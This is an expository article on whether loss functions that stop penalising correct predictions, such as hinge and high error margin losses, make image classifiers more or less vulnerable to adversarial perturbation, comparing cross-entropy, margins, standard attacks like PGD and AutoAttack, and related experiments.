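# Does ending the penalty on correct predictions make classifiers more or less vulnerable to adversarial perturbation?

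## Loss functions, confidence, margins and adversarial attacks

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Neural-network classifiers learn from labelled examples using a loss function, a formula that gives a higher number the worse the network's output is for an example. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss. Nearly everyone uses cross-entropy, which stays above zero even when the network classifies an example correctly. This loss shrinks only as the network becomes more confident, so training keeps raising confidence long after the mistakes are gone. Other loss functions fall to zero, some as soon as the right class has the highest score and others once it leads by a set amount. The example then has no influence on the weights unless its loss rises above zero again.

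Researchers disagree about whether ending the penalty on correct predictions makes a classifier more or less vulnerable to adversarial perturbation, meaning a slight change to the input made to alter the classifier's answer. One reason is that a loss function acts on the network's scores, whereas vulnerability depends on distances between inputs, and the two are only loosely related. The other is that nobody can compute those distances exactly for a large network. Researchers instead attack the network and count the inputs it still classifies correctly, and the choice of training loss may affect how well the attack works as well as how vulnerable the network is.

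### From scores to losses

For each input, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Write $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$, $K$ for the number of classes and $y$ for the true class. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}$$

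Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true class:

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}$$

At any finite logits, $p_y$ is below one, so the loss is positive and its slope with respect to $z_y$, $p_y - 1$, is negative. Each training pass over a correctly classified example therefore still pushes the true logit up slightly and the others down.

The multi-class hinge loss works differently. *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* (2025) writes it as an average of errors, one for each wrong class:

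$$L_{hinge} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j \neq y} \max(0,\; z_j - z_y + \mu)$$

Here $\mu \ge 0$ is the margin, which the designer chooses. A wrong class adds nothing to the loss once its logit is at least $\mu$ below the true class's logit. With $\mu = 0$, every correct prediction has zero loss.

If a network gives four classes the logits [1, −1, −1, −1] and the first class is correct, softmax assigns that class a probability of 0.71, and cross-entropy is 0.34. A hinge loss with a margin of 0.5 is zero, because the correct logit is 2 above every other. Multiplying the logits by five raises the probability to 0.9999 and cuts cross-entropy to about 0.00014, a factor of about 2,500. A network that scaled its logits this way on every input would lower its cross-entropy on examples like this one without changing any of its predictions.

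Cross-entropy also depends on the logits of all the wrong classes, although a prediction is correct whenever the true class's logit exceeds the largest of them. *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* gives an example in which the first class is correct. The logits [0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1] yield the right answer and a cross-entropy of 1.04. The logits [0.6, 0.7, 0.0, −3.5] yield a wrong answer but a lower cross-entropy, 0.98, because the fourth logit is so low. The hinge loss with a margin of 0.5 is zero for the correct output and positive for the wrong one.

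### Four kinds of objective

Error-only losses are zero whenever the predicted class is correct, even if only barely. The simplest example is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. It measures errors directly, but it is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient cannot guide training. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, describe minimising it directly as computationally hard and study cross-entropy as a smoother surrogate. They prove that if the family of models is unrestricted, the error rate exceeds the best possible one by at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy. This guarantee is a good reason to train with cross-entropy, but it covers only unaltered inputs.

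Classifiers can be trained on the 0-1 loss by search. The procedure in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) starts from random weights, changes a few at a time, chooses the threshold that makes the fewest errors on a sample of the data, and keeps the change only if the loss on the full dataset improves. *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020) reports that such classifiers were as accurate as their hinge and logistic counterparts on two-class image tasks. The perceptron loss, $\max(0, \max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y)$, is an error-only loss with a usable gradient. The loss grows with the size of the mistake and is zero when there is none.

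Margin losses are zero once the true logit exceeds every other by a set amount. The hinge loss is the standard example, and the high error margin loss is a recent variant that averages only the larger errors. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), however, uses "margin loss" for the difference $\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y$, without the cut-off at zero. This difference falls without limit as the true logit's lead grows, so training on it would never stop increasing that lead.

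A different group of losses has a finite target and penalises overshooting it. Squared error is the familiar example. If the target is +1 for the true class and −1 for the rest, an output of +5 for the true class is as bad as an output of −3. *Stationary Point Losses for Robust Model* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced losses that add a term to cross-entropy or a similar loss so that its minimum lies at a finite output on the correct side. Squared error is competitive with cross-entropy on ordinary accuracy. It did as well or better in 22 of the 28 language, speech and vision tasks in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020).

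However, whether squared error has a finite target depends on where one applies it. In one set-up in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) applied it after the softmax, with a target of one for the true class and zero for the others. A softmax probability reaches one only at infinite logits, so this version has no finite target in the logits. Its penalty never reaches zero, but it shrinks faster than cross-entropy's as the network becomes confident in the true class.

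Fading is the whole idea of focal loss, which only down-weights correct examples. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for systems that examine around 100,000 candidate locations in an image, nearly all of them empty background. Each easy background patch has a small cross-entropy, but the sum over so many can swamp the few objects of interest. Their remedy multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the probability on the true class grows:

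$$L_{focal} = -(1 - p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 2$, focal loss is 100 times lower than cross-entropy for an example at probability 0.9 and 1,000 times lower at about 0.968, but it is still above zero.

The four-logit example separates the kinds. The squared error here is a sum over the four logits, with targets of +1 and −1.

| Objective | Loss at [1, −1, −1, −1] | Loss at [5, −5, −5, −5] | Where training on the example stops |
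|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.34 | 0.00014 | Nowhere |
| Error-only (perceptron) | 0 | 0 | At any correct prediction |
| Margin (hinge, margin 0.5) | 0 | 0 | Once the true logit leads by 0.5 |
| Finite target (squared error) | 0 | 64 | Only exactly at the target |
| Down-weighting (focal, γ = 2) | 0.028 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | Nowhere |

The dispute concerns error-only and margin losses, because they have a zero-loss region, a range of outputs where the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. The other objectives are useful as comparisons. Squared error with a finite target limits the size of the logits but keeps training on correct examples, and focal loss shrinks the gradient from correct examples without making it zero. If a network trained with either loss is as robust as one trained with a hinge loss, ending the penalty may not be what affects robustness.

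### Confidence and overconfidence

A network's confidence in a prediction is its largest softmax probability, though some researchers use the largest logit instead. A network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the rate at which its predictions are correct, so detecting overconfidence requires comparing predictions with the true labels. A classifier with a confidence of 0.99 is not overconfident if it is right 99 times in 100. Suppose that the network in the four-logit example is right on 90% of inputs that produce those logits. At a confidence of 0.71, it is underconfident. Multiplying the logits by five makes it overconfident without changing its predictions or error rate.

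The choice of training loss can change a classifier's calibration error, the gap between its reported probabilities and the true ones, with little change in accuracy. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) compares small networks trained on synthetic data with squared error and with cross-entropy. The error rates were comparable, but the squared-error networks had a smaller calibration error.

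Classifiers can be severely overconfident on inputs that someone has altered on purpose, but the more confident classifier isn't always the more vulnerable one. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a network that read handwritten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A much simpler softmax classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

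### Output margin and boundary distance

The word "margin" covers two quantities in this literature, and a good deal of the argument turns on keeping them apart. The output margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

The output margin is positive when the prediction is correct, negative when it is wrong, and zero on the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the top two classes tie. The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to the input, in some stated norm, that alters the predicted class. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, calls the output margin the class margin and the boundary distance the input margin. A hinge loss penalizes output margins below a set threshold, but an attacker has to move the input by at least the boundary distance to change the prediction.

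An approximation connects them. If the network were linear near the input, the distance to the boundary with a rival class $j$ would be

$$R(x) \approx \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x) \rVert_q}$$

where the denominator measures how fast the gap between the two logits changes as the input changes. (The norm $q$ is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation.) Multiplying the logits by five multiplies the top and the bottom by five, and the distance stays where it was. In the running example the output margin goes from 2 to 10 with no gain in safety. A large output margin does guarantee something if the network cannot change quickly. If $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the output margin changes per unit of input change, known as a Lipschitz constant, then the boundary distance is at least the output margin divided by $L$. Training that raises both in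 proportion leaves the guarantee unchanged.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated how far 10,000 test images lay from the decision boundary in networks that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to be as harmful as possible. In most of these networks, images with a larger output margin also lay further from the boundary, with correlations of up to 0.86. The two exceptions were trained with methods that directly target boundary distance. Because the correlation is between images within one network, it doesn't justify comparing the output margins of two networks trained with different losses, since their logits may be on different scales.

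The stopping rule can also apply to an example's distance from the decision boundary. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares two methods whose penalty is zero once an example's estimated distance from the boundary reaches a set minimum. However, both methods add this penalty to ordinary cross-entropy, which continues to penalize correct examples beyond that distance.

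### How researchers attack a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" usually means that the size of the change, measured in some norm, is at most a limit ε. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and a common limit for images is 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and a common limit is 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting all of them by 8/255 is within the L-infinity limit but gives an L2 length of about 1.7, far over 0.5. An L2 attacker may change one number by half its range, even though the L-infinity limit forbids it.

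Small perturbations can change a classifier's decision because their effects add up across inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. With thousands of inputs, the total can be large even if no single change is visible.

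Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this to neural networks. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this sort. If a step takes the input outside the permitted limit, PGD moves it back inside before the next step. It can also start over from several random points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form of PGD standard.

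FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker has access to neither. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes query attacks in which the attacker sees the model's scores from more restricted ones in which the attacker sees only the predicted label. Black-box attackers can also use transfer attacks, building adversarial examples on a different model and trying them on the target. A network looks more robust when it is tested with weaker attacks. One of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks was 46% accurate against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% accurate against transfer attacks.

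These percentages are robust accuracies, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after an attack within the perturbation limit. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack does not rule one out, because a better attack might have succeeded. Each figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those inputs.

An attack can fail because of the loss it maximises. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker can reach two outputs. In the first, all classes have nearly equal probability and the true class is slightly ahead. In the second, the true class has just under half the probability and a single rival has just over half. With ten classes, cross-entropy is about 2.3 for the first output and 0.7 for the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the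 first, where the classifier is still right, and misses the second, which is a real adversarial example.

AutoAttack is a fixed group of four attacks that researchers use to make such failures rarer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled it from these parts:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and halves its own step size when progress stalls.
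- Targeted APGD-DLR, the same procedure aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a different loss.
- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, again for nine classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack with 5,000 queries.

The second attack tries to lower a "difference of logits ratio" (DLR), which is the true class's logit minus the targeted wrong class's logit, divided by the gap between the largest logit and the average of the third- and fourth-largest. An untargeted version divides the output margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by five changes neither ratio, so it doesn't affect the attack. Croce and Hein ran the group of attacks on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10%.

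The choice of attack loss still affects measured robustness on today's stronger networks. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. The same network had a robust accuracy of 44.1% against APGD with cross-entropy, 39.6% with untargeted DLR and 38.8% with targeted DLR. A five-point gap between networks trained with different losses could therefore come from the attack alone, if the attack works better against one of them.

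### Three views

One view is that ending the penalty on correct predictions makes a classifier harder to fool, because once the mistakes are gone, cross-entropy mostly inflates the logits and makes the classifier overconfident. The opposite view is that it makes the classifier more vulnerable, because an example that drops out of training as soon as it is correct may stay close to the decision boundary, where a small perturbation is enough to push it across. A third view is that the measured differences come mostly from failed attacks, since the training loss changes the scale and shape of the logits and can cause gradient masking, in which an attack finds no useful gradient although adversarial examples exist nearby.

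## The case that stopping on correct examples protects a classifier

The case for stopping starts from the fact that cross-entropy has no minimum at finite logits. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) covers this in a general theory of loss functions. In that theory, a loss such as the hinge can reach zero because it has a "separation margin", which the logistic loss (cross-entropy on softmax outputs) lacks.

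Suppose a network already classifies every training example correctly. Gao and colleagues prove that some other set of weights also classifies every example correctly and has a lower cross-entropy. To get a lower loss, one only has to multiply the last layer's weights and biases by a constant above one, which multiplies every logit by the same constant. The effect is easy to see when one writes cross-entropy in terms of the gaps between logits:

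$$L_{CE} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Bigr)$$

On a correctly classified example, every gap $z_y - z_j$ is positive, so the multiplication widens all the gaps. Every term in the sum shrinks, and the loss falls. The top two classes still tie at the same inputs, so the decision boundary does not move. The multiplication can be repeated indefinitely, and the loss approaches zero as the weights grow.

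Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured this growth in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*. They split each logit vector into a direction, which determines the predicted class, and a length, which affects only the confidence. As a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average length of its logit vectors kept increasing, both for CIFAR-10 images and for images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This is probably because the network uses the same weights for every input, so weights that have grown to raise confidence on the training images also raise it on unfamiliar ones. In one pair of images in the paper, the network trained with cross-entropy had a confidence of 1.0 on both the familiar image and the unfamiliar one.

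Cross-entropy alone can push the weights to grow without limit, but in most training runs their growth is limited. Wei and colleagues, like most people who train image classifiers, used weight decay, a small penalty on the size of the weights. Cross-entropy plus this penalty has a minimum at finite weights, although the penalty was evidently too weak to prevent overconfidence in their networks.

### The scaling objection

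Higher confidence does not in itself make a classifier easier to fool, because multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves every prediction and every input's distance to the decision boundary unchanged. For example, dividing a trained cross-entropy network's logits by five makes it much less confident but exactly as easy to fool.

Wei and colleagues themselves prove that scaling up the logits never changes the predicted class, and argue from this that logit growth doesn't improve accuracy. By the same reasoning, it doesn't help an attacker either. Overconfidence is a fault when users rely on a classifier's probabilities, but it doesn't imply that the decision boundary is too close to the data.

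The argument therefore needs a second step, and the literature offers two. Gao and colleagues argue that the boundary ends up in a poor place because, during training, the network can lower its loss by scaling up its weights instead of moving the boundary. *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* relies on rejection, in which a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is low, so confidence matters directly even if the boundary does not move.

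### Sharpening the boundary instead of moving it

Gao and colleagues illustrate their account with a two-dimensional problem in which the examples of two classes lie along line segments, with a vertical gap of 1.8 between them. The most robust boundary would run midway between the segments. The researchers trained a two-layer network on these examples with different losses and plotted how the boundary and the confidence around it changed during training.

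With cross-entropy, the network separated the classes, but its boundary ran too close to some examples. Further training mainly narrowed the band of low confidence around the boundary, while some of the last layer's weights kept growing. Gao and colleagues call this sharpening. Focal loss, which down-weights correct examples, left a wider band, but the boundary was still too close and the band still narrowed over time. With a "stationary-point" version of focal loss, which has a minimum at a finite output, the boundary ran parallel to the segments and most of the last layer's weights settled. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second problem, in which the classes form two interlocking crescents.

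The focal-loss result is some evidence against the view that continuing to train on correctly classified examples does harm. Focal loss removes most of these examples' influence, but in this case that did not move the decision boundary away from them.

Gao and colleagues' explanation does not favour stopping either. They draw on earlier work on gradient starvation, in which a network comes to rely on a few highly predictive features. Once those features classify the examples correctly, the loss is small and little gradient remains for learning other features. If that is why the boundary stays in a poor place, a loss that gives correct examples no gradient at all would make the problem worse.

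Their theorem about scaling proves less than the toy experiment suggests. It shows that cross-entropy can approach zero with any boundary that separates the training examples, so a low loss is not evidence of a good boundary. It does not establish which boundary training will reach. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) reports that gradient descent on cross-entropy maximizes the margin in homogeneous networks, which counts against the case for stopping on correct examples.

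The theorem also applies, almost unchanged, to the hinge loss. If a network classifies all its training examples correctly with a smallest output margin of 0.01, multiplying its last layer by 50 raises that margin to 0.5 without moving the boundary. A hinge loss with a margin of 0.5 is then exactly zero on every example. A network with a bad boundary can therefore reach zero hinge loss, whereas its cross-entropy can only get arbitrarily close to zero.

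### What a finite target adds

The stationary-point losses avoid this by penalising overshooting. For two classes, one version adds a term to cross-entropy as follows:

$$L = -\log p_y + \eta\,\bigl(p_y^2 + (1 - p_y)^2\bigr)$$

The added term is smallest when both classes have a probability of one half, so it counteracts the pull towards certainty. When $\eta$ is above 0.5, the two balance at finite logits. With $\eta = 1$, for example, the loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of about 0.81, which puts its logit 1.44 above the other. If the gap grows beyond that, the loss rises and training narrows the gap again.

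Gao and colleagues use this to derive a lemma about where the boundary goes. Suppose there are two classes with one training example each. The loss is lowest when the network gives the first example the logits $[a, -a]$ and the second $[-a, a]$. The difference between the two logits is then $2a$ at the first example and $-2a$ at the second. Because the last layer is linear, this difference is zero at the midpoint between the examples, so the boundary passes through it.

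A hinge loss doesn't have this property. Put the two examples at −1 and +1 on a line, and let the difference between the logits be a straight line in $x$ with slope 5 that crosses zero at 0.9. The example at +1 is only 0.1 from the boundary, but its class leads by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The class of the example at −1 leads by 9.5. Both leads satisfy a hinge loss with a margin of 0.5, so the total loss is zero and nothing moves the boundary towards the middle. A loss with a finite target would penalise the lead of 9.5. Weight decay would also favour the midpoint, because a slope of only 0.5 is sufficient there, but it would do the same for a network trained with cross-entropy.

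Even for the stationary-point losses, the lemma covers a much simpler case than a real network. Its midpoint lies between the two examples' features, the numbers that enter the last layer. An attacker changes pixels, and two images can be far apart in features but close together in pixels. The proof also divides by the difference between the two examples' features as if each example had only one. With several features, a boundary can pass through the midpoint and still run close to both examples.

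Extending the result from one example per class to many is harder still. Gao and colleagues' second theorem covers any number of classes and examples, and places the boundary at the midpoint between any two examples of different classes. It holds only if the loss reaches its lower bound, which requires every example to have exactly the target logits for its class. Suppose one class has an example with feature −1 and the other has examples with features 1 and 3. The boundary would have to be at both 0 and 1, so a linear last layer cannot reach the bound. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the network would have to give all 5,000 the same logits.

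Gao and colleagues also report higher accuracy under several white-box attacks, but the losses they use have a finite target and no zero-loss region. If those gains are real, they support keeping the logits near a target rather than ignoring an example once it is correct.

### The high error margin loss

*A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* argues for a loss that stops penalizing correct predictions. It makes three criticisms of cross-entropy, which relate to robustness in different ways. The first is that cross-entropy makes classifiers overconfident on both training examples and unfamiliar inputs.

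The second criticism is that cross-entropy can fall even while the true class's lead over its closest rival shrinks. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) likewise notes that cross-entropy does not necessarily widen the gap between the true class and a given rival. This is closer to what an attacker exploits, because only one rival has to overtake the true class to change the prediction. However, the criticism is about which logits the loss depends on, and a loss can fix that while still penalizing correct predictions. The replacement loss in that paper acts on one rival at a time, and for two classes it equals twice the ordinary cross-entropy, which never reaches zero.

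The third is that continued updates overwrite weights. An update on an example that the network already handles well may change weights that other examples depend on. According to the paper, this should hurt rare classes when the training data are unbalanced, and old tasks when a network learns several in succession. In the experiments on successive tasks, the new loss did considerably better than cross-entropy in 11 of 16 conditions. Overwriting might also affect where the boundary lies, which would support the case for stopping in a way that avoids the scaling objection. But the paper does not develop the idea for adversarial perturbation, and better memory for old tasks is only indirect evidence for it.

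The ordinary hinge loss trains deep networks to noticeably lower accuracy than cross-entropy, despite any advantages of stopping. The paper attributes this to averaging over all classes and then over a batch of examples, since nearly all the errors are zero late in training. In a batch of 128 images with 100 classes, a single remaining error of 0.6 gives an average of about 0.00005 over all 12,800 entries. The network still has a mistake to correct, but the gradient is so small that learning has practically ended. Summing the errors instead would solve this but make the loss enormous at the start of training, when most errors are large.

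The high error margin (HEM) loss changes the averaging. Write $e_i$ for the hinge error of class $i$, which is $\max(0, z_i - z_y + \mu)$ for a wrong class and zero for the true one, and write $\bar e$ for the mean of these errors over all $K$ classes. HEM averages only the errors at or above the mean:

$$L_{HEM} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[e_i \ge \bar e]\; e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[e_i \ge \bar e]}$$

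Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training treats $\bar e$ as a constant when computing gradients, and averages the loss over only the examples in a batch whose loss is above zero. In the batch with one remaining error of 0.6, HEM is therefore 0.6, and the gradient from that error is 12,800 times larger than under the ordinary hinge loss.

Suppose the logits are [0, 1, 0, 0], the first class is correct, and the margin is 0.5. The second class has an error of 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, the third and fourth each have an error of 0.5, and the true class has none. The mean of the four errors is 0.625, which is the ordinary hinge loss. Only the error of 1.5 is at or above the mean, so HEM is 1.5.

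The January 2025 version of the paper gives 0.88 for this case, which comes from taking the square root of each error before averaging. The roots 1.22, 0.71 and 0.71 (rounded) are all above the overall mean of 0.66, and their average is 0.88. All the paper's worked values for the hinge loss and HEM fit this pattern, although its equations contain no square root. Taking the square root doesn't change the order of the examples from best to worst, but it would change training. The slope of a square root gets steeper as the error approaches zero, so the largest gradients would come from errors the network had almost eliminated.

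An experiment on CIFAR-100 tested HEM's two changes to the ordinary hinge loss separately. The ordinary loss gave an accuracy of 70.1%. Leaving the zeros out of the average raised it to 74.9%, and also discarding the errors below the mean left it there, so ignoring the zeros accounts for nearly all the improvement. Discarding the small errors while still counting them as zeros in the average raised accuracy from 70.1% to 73.1%. This doesn't fit the paper's explanation very well, because discarding them this way makes the loss even smaller, which ought to end learning sooner. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, all four versions were within 0.1 points of one another.

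On clean images, HEM was on average about one percentage point less accurate than cross-entropy across fifteen combinations of dataset and network. Spratling and Schütt (2025), in *HEM*, a revised version of the same paper, describe it as slightly worse on both clean and corrupted images when the classes are balanced. The comparison may understate the accuracy HEM can reach, because all the training settings came from work with cross-entropy. Halving the initial learning rate raised one HEM network's accuracy from 94.7% to 95.3%.

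Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with margins that differed by a factor of more than 100 had similar accuracy, as the paper had predicted, because a network can scale its logits to suit any margin. As the scaling objection implies, requiring a lead of 10 instead of 0.1 need not move the boundary. Setting $\mu = 0$, which makes the loss zero as soon as the prediction is correct, lowered accuracy from about 94% to 90.7%, so an error-only loss of this kind stops too early even for clean images.

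The margin controls confidence. For CIFAR-10 the paper uses a margin of 0.2. If the true logit leads each of the nine others by exactly 0.2, the loss is zero and the softmax probability is only 0.12. With a margin of 10, the same calculation gives 0.9996. Confidence therefore stays low because the penalty ends at a small lead, not simply because it ends. A network that stops at a small enough lead may be badly underconfident, with probabilities far below its accuracy.

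### LogitNorm as a margin-like loss

Wei and colleagues had a different remedy for overconfidence. Their loss, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector by its own length before applying softmax and cross-entropy:

$$L_{LN} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y / (\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i / (\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a small constant, 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Multiplying all the logits by five doesn't change this loss, so the network can lower it only by changing the direction of the logit vector. The cross-entropy network had a confidence of 1.0 on both the familiar and the unfamiliar image, while a LogitNorm network had 0.66 on the familiar one and 0.14 on the unfamiliar one. When Wei and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the cross-entropy network also accepted 50.3% of the SVHN images, and the LogitNorm network accepted 8.0%.

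They attribute this to the normalisation. *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* attributes it mainly to the low temperature, which makes the softmax so steep that the loss is practically zero once the true class has a large enough lead. On this reading, LogitNorm is effectively a margin loss, and it works because learning stops on examples that have reached that lead. The values below are for four classes, the first of which is correct. Those for the hinge loss and HEM use a margin of 0.5 and are computed from the equations as printed.

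| Logits | Cross-entropy | Hinge | HEM | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1] | 1.04 | 0 | 0 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| [0.6, 0.5, 0.0, −0.7] | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| [0.6, 0.7, 0.0, −3.5] | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| [0.0, 1.0, 0.0, 0.0] | 1.74 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 25.00 |

LogitNorm behaves much like the margin losses here, although Wei and colleagues prove that it has a positive lower bound and so never reaches zero. With ten classes and a temperature of 1, that bound is about 0.80, which they say can make training difficult. At a temperature of 0.04, it is about 10⁻²¹, and an example with a loss near that has practically no effect on the weights.

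HEM offers some support for the margin reading. It does not normalise the logits, yet it recognised images from unknown classes about as well as LogitNorm, so normalisation is probably unnecessary. Stopping may not explain the result, however, because both losses also remove the incentive to scale up the logits indefinitely. The ordinary hinge loss also stops, but it was no better than cross-entropy at the same task, which the paper attributes to poor training.

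### Rejecting the inputs a classifier is unsure of

The overconfidence argument has a second step, rejection, which doesn't depend on the boundary. *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* reports that robust accuracy was low for every loss it tested, because none of the networks had been adversarially trained. It argues that such a network can still be robust if it recognises altered images and declines to classify them. It counts an altered image as handled correctly if the network classifies it correctly and accepts it, or misclassifies it and rejects it. The network rejects images below a confidence threshold, which is set so that it accepts 95% of the clean test images it classifies correctly. HEM networks did better than cross-entropy networks on this measure.

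The scaling objection is weaker here, but it still partly applies. The defense depends on altered images getting lower confidence than clean ones, so lowering every confidence would be useless if the threshold fell with them. When the confidence score is the largest logit, multiplying all the logits by five multiplies every score and the threshold by five, and the network rejects the same images. With softmax probabilities and more than two classes, scaling can change the order. Suppose one image has logits [3, 2, −5, −5], which give a confidence of 0.73, and another has logits [1.5, 0, 0, 0], which give 0.60. After multiplication by five, the first has a confidence of 0.993 and the second 0.998. A threshold between the two confidences would therefore reject the second image before scaling and the first image after it.

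The experiments with HEM's margin fit this. When a large margin made the logits large, softmax confidence became worse at separating known classes from unknown ones, but the largest logit could still separate them. Cross-entropy may therefore harm rejection partly because of the choice of score, which one can change after training.

Results on unknown classes may also not carry over to attacks. A photograph of a house number hasn't been altered to raise the network's confidence, but an attacker who knows that the classifier rejects uncertain inputs can search for an altered image that it misclassifies with high confidence. Rejecting uncertain inputs therefore protects the classifier only to the extent that such images are hard to find.

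## The case that correct examples should keep being trained on

The argument for continuing to train on correct examples is that those nearest the decision boundary are the easiest for an attacker to flip. An error-only loss has zero gradient on these examples, so training on them does not move the boundary away. A margin loss applies until the correct class's logit leads by a set amount, but the network can reach that lead by scaling up its logits, without moving the boundary. Either loss can therefore drop an example while a small perturbation is still enough to flip it.

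Cross-entropy still penalizes these examples. In the earlier case of two training examples at −1 and +1, the hinge loss left the boundary at 0.9, with a lead of 0.5 at the close example and 9.5 at the distant one. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the lead $m$ is $-1/(1+e^{m})$, which is −0.38 for the close example and −0.000075 for the distant one. The close example therefore has about 5,000 times as much influence on the next update, which moves the boundary towards the middle.

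The close example's influence shrinks as the boundary moves away from it. When gradient descent has moved the boundary to 0.36, the example's lead is 4.5 and its gradient has shrunk to −0.011, so the boundary is still moving in the right direction, but far more slowly.

### Learning only from mistakes

Pache and van Rossum (2023), in *Lazy learning*, tested what happens when a network learns only from its errors. They wanted to save energy, since every update uses some in both brains and computers. In what they call pure lazy learning, the network skips the update whenever it classifies an example correctly. Otherwise it makes the usual update, which in their experiments was based on squared error.

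Pache and van Rossum first tested lazy learning on two clusters of points that a straight line can separate. Pure lazy learning stopped as soon as every point was on the right side, so its final weights depended on its starting weights, as they do with the perceptron. One starting point led to what they call a fragile solution, with weights so close to the edge of the region of perfect accuracy that a slight change to them would have caused many errors.

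They then trained small networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Ordinary training reached 97.5% test accuracy within ten passes through the data. Pure lazy learning didn't reach that in fifty passes, whatever the size of the network. Its training accuracy kept rising towards 100% while its test accuracy levelled off. The HEM network with a margin of zero, which also stopped at the first correct answer, lost about three points of accuracy in a similar way.

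Part of the trouble may come from wrong labels. One MNIST training image looks like a 7 but is labelled 4. Late in pure lazy learning, few errors remain, so an image like this can dominate the updates and pull the network towards a bad solution. Under ordinary training, thousands of correctly classified digits counteract its effect. Correct examples therefore also hold the boundary in place while the network corrects its remaining errors.

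In the version of their method that Pache and van Rossum call lazy learning, any example the network has ever misclassified stays in training for good, even after the network gets it right. This restored test accuracy to about the level of ordinary training. On an MNIST-style dataset four times as large, a network trained this way reached the ordinary network's best accuracy, about 99.2%, in less than a seventh of the computing time.

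The remedy supports continued training on the correct examples that the network once got wrong, but not on all correct examples. On MNIST, lazy learning remembered at most 17% of the training images and never learned from the rest, yet its test accuracy hardly suffered. The remembered examples probably lie near the boundary. A margin loss makes a similar selection, based on the size of each example's lead.

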